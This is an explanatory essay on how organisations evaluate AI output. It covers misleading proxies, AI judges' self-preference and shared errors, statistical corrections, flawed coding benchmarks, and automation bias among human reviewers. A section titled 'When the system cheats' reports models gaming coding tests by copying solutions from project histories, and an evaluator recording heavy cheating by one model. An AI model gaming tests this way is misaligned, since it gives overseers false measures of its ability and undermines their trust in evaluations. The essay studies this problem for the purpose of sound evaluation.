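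Loan default is a proxy too, in this case for creditworthiness. The lender counts a borrower as a success even if she repays only by falling behind on her rent. So even if the lender learned which of the 10,000 applicants would have repaid, it could still be wrong about which were good borrowers.

In software development, a proxy can differ greatly from the result people want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone on a task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all of them, compared with using none.

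| What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for use) | 1.3 times |

A company that judged AI coding tools by lines of code would think they had transformed its business, but if it counted releases it would see a gain of 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and launching products, and more code doesn't help much if the reviewers are already busy.

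A release isn't the final result either, since somebody has to want the software. The researchers looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. This may be because the new apps were poor or because people hadn't found them yet, but the data don't show which.

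The study also wasn't a randomised experiment, measured quality only indirectly, and didn't cover software that companies build for their own use. A release may now contain more improvements than it used to. These limitations make it hard to say how much the tools are worth, but lines of code are still a poor measure of their value.

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems, though their results depend heavily on the tools and the people. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues at the research organisation METR, in which AI coding agents reduced experienced developers' productivity by 19%. Other studies of agents found gains of 35% to 40%. The tools have improved considerably since the trial, so it provides little evidence about current ones. It is still a useful warning for managers who count commits, because a developer can make more commits while taking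 longer to finish the job.

The service desk could make the same mistake. If AI lets it send three times as many replies per hour, its productivity report will look excellent, even if half of those replies go to customers writing in again because the previous answer was wrong.

### Why people become confident anyway

People who see few of their mistakes often become more confident, a tendency known as the illusion of validity. In 1978, Einhorn and Hogarth proposed a model of how people learn and maintain confidence in their own judgment, based on how often they receive positive and negative feedback and how much each kind matters to them. A loan officer at the lender gets mostly positive feedback, because 95 of every 100 applicants she approves repay. She never finds out which of the applicants she declined would also have repaid.

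Her 95% is also less impressive than it sounds. If 3,000 of the declined applicants would have repaid, then 8,700 of the 10,000 people who apply each month would repay. Someone who approved applicants by lottery would see 87% of them repay, and could easily believe she was good at judging applicants. The lender's managers can make the same mistake when they read a report on their AI system, particularly if nobody tells them the repayment rate a lottery would have produced.

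Raising the stakes may not help. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) cite evidence in *Behavioral Decision Theory* that larger rewards don't necessarily reduce extreme overconfidence. They also question whether people will turn to experts when a decision is important enough, since this assumes that people know what they don't know. The review predates modern AI and concerns human judgment, but humans still decide whether to commission an audit, and a lender that sees 95% of its loans repaid has little reason to think it needs one.

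## How reliable is evaluation by AI systems?

AI evaluation is most reliable when an answer can be checked against something outside the model. For example, a program can run a piece of code, or compare the warranty date in a draft with the date in the sales database. When the evaluation requires judgement, such as whether a reply deals with the customer's problem, AI is still fast and cheap, but the evaluator often makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking.

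The main attraction of AI evaluation is coverage. In *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, Hill (2026) hypothesises that a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions could check all of them if machine evaluation became cheap enough. The service desk's supervisor reads 100 of the 10,000 replies sent each month and finds about four of the 400 wrong ones. An AI evaluator that read them all and caught only a quarter of the errors would find 100. Hill warns that somebody still has to write the criteria, assemble the evidence and deal with the cases the evaluator flags.

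### A model that checks its own answer

Self-evaluation takes seconds and needs no second supplier. The organisation can also ask the model to correct any mistakes it finds, which may remove slips such as promising different refunds in the first and last paragraphs of a draft.

Early research found that models were poor at checking their own reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reported that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The main obstacle seemed to be finding the error, since *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models could correct a mistake once told where it was. A review of this work in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) added that the revised answers were often worse than the originals.

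Revision can do harm because most answers are already right. Suppose the desk asks its system to reconsider every draft, and the system corrects half of the 400 wrong replies but introduces errors into 3% of the 9,600 right ones. The desk then sends 488 wrong replies, 200 old and 288 new, which is 88 more than before.

Current models reason far better than those of 2023, so these studies are weak evidence of how often a current model would find its own mistakes. A better model still can't find an error that depends on information it doesn't have, such as the applicant's change of employer. Outside information was also what helped the 2023 models. They wrote better code when they saw the results of running it, and they corrected answers more effectively with a search engine or a calculator. The desk would probably gain more from giving its system the customer's order record and asking it to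 compare the two than from asking whether it is sure.

### What a judge catches

An organisation can choose a different model for an AI judge, give it extra documents and change its written rubric without changing the system that does the work. Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with people, which doesn't measure how many real faults it finds.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) compared an AI agent's automatic checks with a full human review of the transcripts. The agent takes food and drink orders in conversation, and all three researchers work for Lumivate, the company that makes it. In one batch, the checks caught two of the nine recurring problems the human review found. In another batch of 100 conversations, the review confirmed 23 distinct defects and the checks flagged none.

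The judge caused only part of this failure. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with confirming the order or with the contents of the cart. But the rubric had only three categories (the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation), so 113 of the 114 ended up under tone of voice. The final pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so none of the 125 notes could stop a faulty version from passing.

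Other faults were hard to detect from a single reply. In one test conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge can score the last message for tone without checking whether the cart contains milk. The service desk would also find it hard to spot a reply that contradicts what it told the customer a week earlier.

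Zhang and colleagues tested one agent for one coffee brand, in simulated conversations that over-represented difficult cases, so their percentages may not apply elsewhere. They propose adding the missing categories to the rubric and letting a low score fail a conversation, but they haven't yet tested how much this would help. Any organisation that already has a judge can still easily check whether the faults it reports lead to any action.

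### Judges that favour familiar text

AI judges also tend to overrate text like their own, a bias known as self-preference. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises research from 2024 that found this bias in many popular models. Models that were better at recognising their own writing tended to favour it more, and the preference grew stronger when models repeatedly revised their own text.

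Self-preference is difficult to measure because a model might score its own answers highly because they are better, not because it is biased. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two explanations using four families of models that anyone can download. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total. No judge scored its own output, so the study measured preference for answers from other models in the same family.

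Awuni and colleagues found that AI judges favoured answers from their own model family by an average of 6.7 percentage points across four families, with a range from 3.4 to 8.4. They compared the support each family's answers received from its own judge with the support the same answers received from the other judges. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges, while Yi's received 49.7% and 42.1%, so both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers is misleading, because the result also depends on how good the answers are. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked strongly biased, at 16 points, and the Yi judge looked neutral, but Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

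Familiarity may explain much of AI judges' preference for text from their own model family. Such text was about twice as predictable to them, and adjusting for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the preference. The models date from 2024, so today's judges may have a larger or smaller bias.

A detailed rubric doesn't always stop an AI judge from favouring its own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined HealthBench, which scores answers to health questions against written criteria. One small model from the Gemma family overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, while models from the Llama family showed no strong preference. Bias was comparatively low on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found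 that a judge's later training and the style of the answers both influence the bias. However, it used three other AI models as its standard of true quality, and they may also be biased.

The order of the answers caused an even larger problem in the study by Awuni and colleagues. When they swapped the two answers, the judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases. Random choices would have produced a different winner in about 50%, so position must have influenced the judges, and they did mostly favour whichever answer came first.

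Suppose the desk wants to compare its current drafting model with a rival's. If the judge comes from the current model's family, its preference for that family could decide a close contest. The desk should choose a judge from neither family, show it each pair of replies in both orders, and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order. Scoring one reply at a time avoids order effects but not the family preference.

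### Errors that models share

An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates, even if the two come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A more accurate judge may therefore share more errors with the system it checks.

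Kim and colleagues also showed how this distorts a judge's scores. A judge marks another model's wrong answer correct when it has the same answer itself, and marks a right answer incorrect when its own answer is wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. If the desk's judge and drafting model both wrongly treat a standard warranty as lasting two years, the judge will approve the error every time.

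More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which model was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors in three models' forecasts had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

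An organisation can work out how much independent information a panel of judges contains. Suppose each judge's error has variance v and every pair of judges has error correlation r. The average of n such judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m fully independent judges has variance v/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent votes the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

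Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent votes, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 2. Adding more judges soon adds little, because the equivalent number of independent votes can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is about 2.3 here.

| Error correlation (r) | Nine judges are worth | A hundred judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 votes | 100 votes |
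| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation was 0.39, which gives the panel 2.2 effective votes. When the models chose the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel had two effective votes.

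The panel was right on 72.0% of the items in the main task, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual strengths and weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, because their errors became more similar. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one.

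Part of the correlation may come from the task, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are defensible minority opinions. But the people were more independent, with ten of them equivalent to between four and six independent votes. The correlation was also high on the second task, which had definite right answers.

A panel may still help an organisation that doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli cites research by Verga and colleagues (2024) in which panels of small, varied models did better than a single large judge, and notes that panels usually improve on an average judge. Finding the best judge requires cases with known answers. If the service desk has those, it can test each judge and may not need a panel. Otherwise, it shouldn't treat nine approvals as nine separate opinions.

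### Correcting a judge's count

An organisation can still use a flawed judge to estimate an error rate if it knows how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the desk's judge catches 70% of wrong replies and wrongly flags 3% of right ones. Each month it flags 280 of the 400 wrong replies and 288 of the 9,600 right ones, a total of 568, or 5.7% of all replies. The true error rate is 4%, so a manager who treated every flag as an error would overestimate it.

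The correction reverses this calculation. If e is the true error rate, c the judge's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate, the judge flags a share of ce + f(1 − e). Rearranging gives the formula that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses:

e = (flagged share − f) / (c − f)

For the desk, this is (0.057 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or 4%. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and it was published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It corrects only the total, so the desk still doesn't know which 288 of its 568 flagged replies are fine, or which 120 wrong replies the judge missed.

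The desk has to estimate c and f by comparing the judge with people on a sample of replies, and a small mistake in f, the false-alarm rate, can greatly change the calculated error rate. If the desk believes f is 2% when it is really 3%, it will calculate an error rate of 5.4%. The problem gets worse as errors get rarer. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), when one item in a thousand breaks the rules, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand makes about half of the judge's detections false.

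*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the remaining uncertainty. If the desk checks its judge against 100 wrong replies and 100 right ones, the 95% range for the desk's error rate runs from zero to about 8%. Checking 1,000 right replies instead of 100 narrows the range to between about 2% and 6%. But a person who read 1,100 randomly chosen replies without the judge would get a range of about 3% to 5%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people alone can give the more precise estimate under some conditions, and this applies to the desk because its errors are rare and its judge is mediocre. The judge is more useful for finding wrong replies, because about half of those it flags are wrong, compared with one in 25 of the desk's unsorted replies.

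The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers and applied them to 65,704 pairs. Some of these were of a kind not in the original sample, and the researchers called their assumption plausible but untested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another model's answers without justification. If the desk changes its drafting model, the new model's errors may be harder for the judge to catch. If they are, the old correction will make the new model look better than it is.

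No correction works when an AI judge flags nothing. The formula then gives an error rate of zero or below, whatever the true rate is. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their batch of 100 conversations, where the automatic checks reported no failures and people found 23 defects.

### Tests that run the output

Automatic tests can evaluate output without relying on a model's opinion. A program runs the output, or compares it with a reliable record, and reports whether it meets a fixed condition. The desk could test whether every refund in a draft matches the order record, and the lender could test whether its system applied the debt limit to every applicant. Such tests are fast enough to cover every case and aren't biased towards familiar text, but they check only the conditions that someone wrote into them.

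Software has the most developed tests of this kind, and even these can be badly wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds if the fixed software passes all of them. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In about 49, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In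 about 26 others, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems in the audit, and the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the full set. But the audit covered only problems that a model had struggled with, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong repairs. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair or details of the description for some problems, which means the models had seen those problems in training. A high score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill.

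OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 judged 249 broken. The gap was widest for tests that let incomplete repairs pass, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent review in 4.1%. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so any flaws there were not counted. A separate audit by one individual, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, a narrower category than broken.

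### When the system cheats

A system can also pass a test without solving the task itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The evaluator has to decide how to score such attempts, and this decision can affect the result more than any other factor.

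METR (2026) met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same test setup. R&D World reports three estimates from the same evaluation:

| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
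|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates robust, partly because the test has few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so a few decisions about cheating can change the estimate a lot.

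For an organisation that wants the work done, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three scoring rules. Counting it as success measures how well the model can satisfy the test. Discarding attempts that involve cheating can inflate the model's score if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do honestly, because this removes likely failures and keeps successes. Counting cheating as failure still depends on detecting it, and may understate what the model could have done without cheating.

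The evaluation also shows how hard it is to be fully independent of a provider. METR could read the model's raw reasoning because OpenAI gave it access. METR received sensitive information on the condition that OpenAI's communications and legal team review and approve its post before publication.

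## What do human supervisors catch, and what do they miss?

Human supervisors can catch errors that an AI judge would miss, because they know the work and can check information outside the file. A supervisor at the service desk may remember that the company changed its returns policy on Monday, even if nobody has updated the documents the AI uses. But supervisors also approve many wrong outputs, particularly when the AI is usually right and they have little time.

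### Why reviewers miss errors

At the desk, 96 of every 100 drafts are right, and about two-thirds of runs of ten contain no error. A supervisor therefore gets far more practice approving drafts than rejecting them, and she may understandably start to feel that close reading is a waste of time.

The reviewer may not have time to check every draft carefully. If a careful check, with the customer's order open beside the draft, takes three minutes, checking all 10,000 drafts would take 500 hours a month. One reviewer working 150 hours a month would have 54 seconds per draft, which is enough to read it but probably not to look up the order.

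The draft also influences her before she has formed an opinion of her own. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information we receive. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to measure it, called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Here I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a loan officer puts an applicant's risk of default at 10%, the model estimates 20% and she settles on 15%, the weight is 0.5. Moving halfway is generally sensible when the advice is well meant and independent, but people move only about 30% of the way on average. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first never makes an initial estimate, so neither she nor her employer can tell how far the answer moved her.

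Some reviewers suspect that an output is wrong but can't do much about it. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, points out that a policy can promise human review without specifying what the reviewer sees, how long she has or whether she can reject an output without penalty. If her manager expects several hundred decisions by the end of the day, she will probably be reluctant to reject many. A loan officer who sees only a score and an unexplained confidence percentage has no basis for disagreeing.

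### How strong is automation bias?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission). A supervisor who approves a draft with the wrong warranty date makes an error of commission. If the desk's AI judge highlights suspicious drafts and she skims the rest, she is likely to make errors of omission.

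Some of the largest effects come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
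|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when they saw a wrong suggestion. The suggestions were simulated, and nearly a third of the later ones were wrong, so the percentages may not apply to a real product. The run of ten correct suggestions is less artificial, since the desk's supervisors will often see such a run in normal work.

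Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. The AI improved accuracy overall, but the experts abandoned correct estimates to follow wrong predictions at a rate of about 7%. Some of these reversals may have happened without the AI, because people don't always give the same estimate twice. Time pressure didn't make the reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

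The 7% isn't directly comparable with the figures for mammograms. It counts only correct answers that an expert later gave up. The radiologists never rated the same mammogram without a suggestion, so some of them might have got the difficult mammograms wrong even without one.

Training people to question AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on average and the others scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage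 points. Because the trial had no group without AI, the 14 points combine any harm from the wrong advice with the loss of the correct advice that the other group received.

The effort of correcting an error also affects whether people reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check suggested greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Workers who had to correct wrong figures were more likely to accept them than workers who only had to flag them. A supervisor who must rewrite the drafts she rejects has a similar incentive to accept poor ones. In the study, bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Workers' attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, best predicted their performance, and sceptics found errors more reliably.

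*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, provides good evidence that the doctors in it weren't simply copying the AI. It compared the notes of doctors whose patients had first used a chatbot with those of doctors who had no such help. A classifier couldn't reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The trial is weaker evidence of how doctors would respond to a wrong assessment, because a doctor and a chatbot that are both right will often reach the same diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so an organisation can't assume that a figure measured in a hospital applies to its own reviewers.

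### What an override rate can tell

Organisations often judge their reviewers by the override rate, the share of outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. Suppose a supervisor reviews 10,000 draft replies to customers, of which 400 (4%) are wrong. She catches 60% of the wrong drafts and rejects 2% of the right ones, so she overrides 240 wrong drafts and 192 right ones. Her override rate is 4.3%, close to the error rate, even though 160 wrong replies still reach customers and 44% of her overrides are mistaken. A manager who compared only the two rates might wrongly conclude that she catches nearly every error.

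Reviewers of very different quality can have the same override rate:

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected | Total overrides | Wrong replies sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more careful colleague | 360 | 72 | 432 | 40 |
| The supervisor | 240 | 192 | 432 | 160 |
| Someone who rejects drafts at random | 17 | 415 | 432 | 383 |

Changes in the override rate are also ambiguous. If a better model halves the number of wrong drafts to 200, the supervisor rejects 120 of them and 196 right ones, so her rate falls to 3.2%. If the model stays the same but she gets tired and catches only 30% of the wrong drafts, she rejects 120 wrong drafts and 192 right ones, so her rate falls to 3.1%. The rates are almost identical, but the desk sends 80 wrong replies in the first case and 280 in the second.

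A manager can still use override rates to spot problems that need investigation. If a supervisor has approved 10,000 drafts without changing one, and customers have found errors in some of them, her review isn't working. If two supervisors receive drafts at random and one overrides five times as many as the other, they are applying different standards, although the rates don't show whose are better. To find out how many overrides are mistaken and how many errors the supervisor misses, someone has to check samples of both the drafts she overrode and the drafts she approved. In this example, 160 of the 9,568 approved drafts are wrong, so a careful reader would find about eight wrong drafts in a random sample of 500.

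A lender never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. If it judges its loan officers by the outcomes of their overrides, it can therefore find that they are too generous but not that they are too strict.

### When output grows faster than review

AI can also increase the amount of work that people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (changes accepted into the company's code) per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

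| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, merge and revert rates changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it declined from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly.

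The company may have lost little by reducing human review, perhaps because the AI-written code was good, the automated reviewers caught most of the faults, or the old human reviews had rarely found anything serious. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is consistent with little having been lost.

The other possible explanation is that the company stopped finding its mistakes. The merge rate partly measures how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high because they have become lenient. A revert requires somebody to notice a fault, and some faults take months to appear. The percentage of changes reverted can also fall while the number of reverts grows. At the usage levels of April 2026, there were about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer, but they made up a smaller share of pull requests because the number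 of pull requests had grown by more.

He and colleagues take the flat rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. That assessment seems right. The study also covered a single company with many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its doubling of output may be close to the best that others can expect.

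Studies of other projects disagree on whether AI-written code gets less attention from reviewers. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied received more comments than those from humans. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, reports a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points in review rates between AI-assisted and other pull requests, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor. None of these measures shows how many faults the reviewers found.

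### Agreement between reviewers

Agreement between two reviewers is poor reassurance if both have read the same AI output. Organisations often add a second reviewer for important decisions and are reassured when the two agree, but Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate the quality of people's work when the same suggestions have influenced all of them.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of scientific peer review, using one paper that a major AI conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8 out of 10. Four new people received a critique of the paper by ChatGPT-5.1, without a score, and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. All four found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and only two consulted the paper itself. The AI gave the paper an 8 when it rated it from its own critique.

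The new ratings may be closer together because the shared critique anchored everyone. But the study covered only one paper and four people, so the narrower range could easily be chance. The new ratings also came from different people doing a different task, and the original scores date from after the paper's authors had replied to criticism. Wang and colleagues present the study as a test of whether their procedure is workable, and it can't show how AI critiques affect reviewers in general. At most, it gives the desk a reason to have second reviewers read the customer's message before any AI summary.

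### Expert verdicts as labels

Experts disagree about difficult cases even without AI, as the original scores of 3 and 8 for the same paper show. This disagreement causes problems when an organisation uses expert verdicts as labels, as it did for the hospital managers whose AI tools scored well but disappointed them.

In their 2021 study of that hospital, Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish experts' "know-what", the answers they give, from their "know-how", how they reach those answers in practice. The labels recorded only the answers. Similarly, a label at the desk might record that a supervisor rejected a draft, but not that she first checked the order and phoned the warehouse, so an AI system that learns from the label would learn nothing about those checks.

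Mistaken overrides also make poor labels. Suppose the desk treats its supervisor's 432 overrides as the complete list of wrong drafts, and uses that list to test a perfect AI judge. The judge flags exactly the 400 wrong drafts, but only 240 of them are on the list. It therefore appears to catch 56% of errors (240 of 432), and 40% of its flags look like false alarms. The desk might reject this judge in favour of one that repeats the supervisor's mistakes.

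Some questions have more reliable answers than others. Wang and colleagues classify ten criteria for judging papers and find that only one, whether the report is complete, has a relatively reliable answer at the time of review. Reviewers can partly check whether the methods are sound, but they can't yet know how important the work will be. The desk could divide its own criteria this way. Supervisors can check a refund amount against the order record, but two sensible supervisors may disagree about whether a reply sounds sympathetic. For questions like that, the desk should have two people judge independently and keep both verdicts, because a single verdict would hide any disagreement.

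Disagreement between an expert and an AI can be useful if somebody investigates it. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital who used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools often contradicted the radiologists' first judgement without giving reasons. Radiologists in only one department regularly worked out how the AI's finding related to their own and used it in their final decision. Those in the other two generally didn't incorporate the AI's results. An organisation that counted all three departments as having "human oversight of AI" would miss this difference.

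### Rules that only require a person

Many laws and company policies require a human reviewer, with no check on whether that person can do the job. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that these policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In Green's view, the policies can make matters worse, because an agency may rely on the promised oversight, adopt a flawed algorithm, and then avoid responsibility for the harm it causes.

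*Humanwashing*, which draws on Green's work, compares vague claims about human oversight to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental credentials. It also identifies a legal incentive for companies to add a person to the process. Some protections in European data law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may escape them this way even if the person changes very little.

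The evidence on whether adding a person improves decisions is discouraging. *Humanwashing* cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combinations also tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. This fits the desk's example, where a supervisor who is less accurate than the system on routine drafts will reject many correct ones. However, a combination can do worse than the better of the two and still improve on the staff's own work, and an organisation often doesn't know in advance which of the two is better.

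Green's criticism applies most strongly to policies that treat a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, and less to an organisation that measures what its reviewers catch and changes their work accordingly. The Mondaq article similarly distinguishes between the control a policy describes, the mechanism that makes it work, and the evidence that it worked in a given case.

### Designs that help

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). The lender could have a loan officer record her decision and reasons before it shows her the model's score. It would then have two separate opinions and could measure how much the score changes her mind. Because this takes longer, the lender might do it only for large loans and a random selection of others. Supervisors at the desk could look up just the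 key fact, such as the refund owed, before opening the AI's draft, since the desk would gain nothing from AI drafting if they had to write every reply first.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the relevant line of the warranty would probably help the desk's supervisors more than a paragraph on why the draft is correct.

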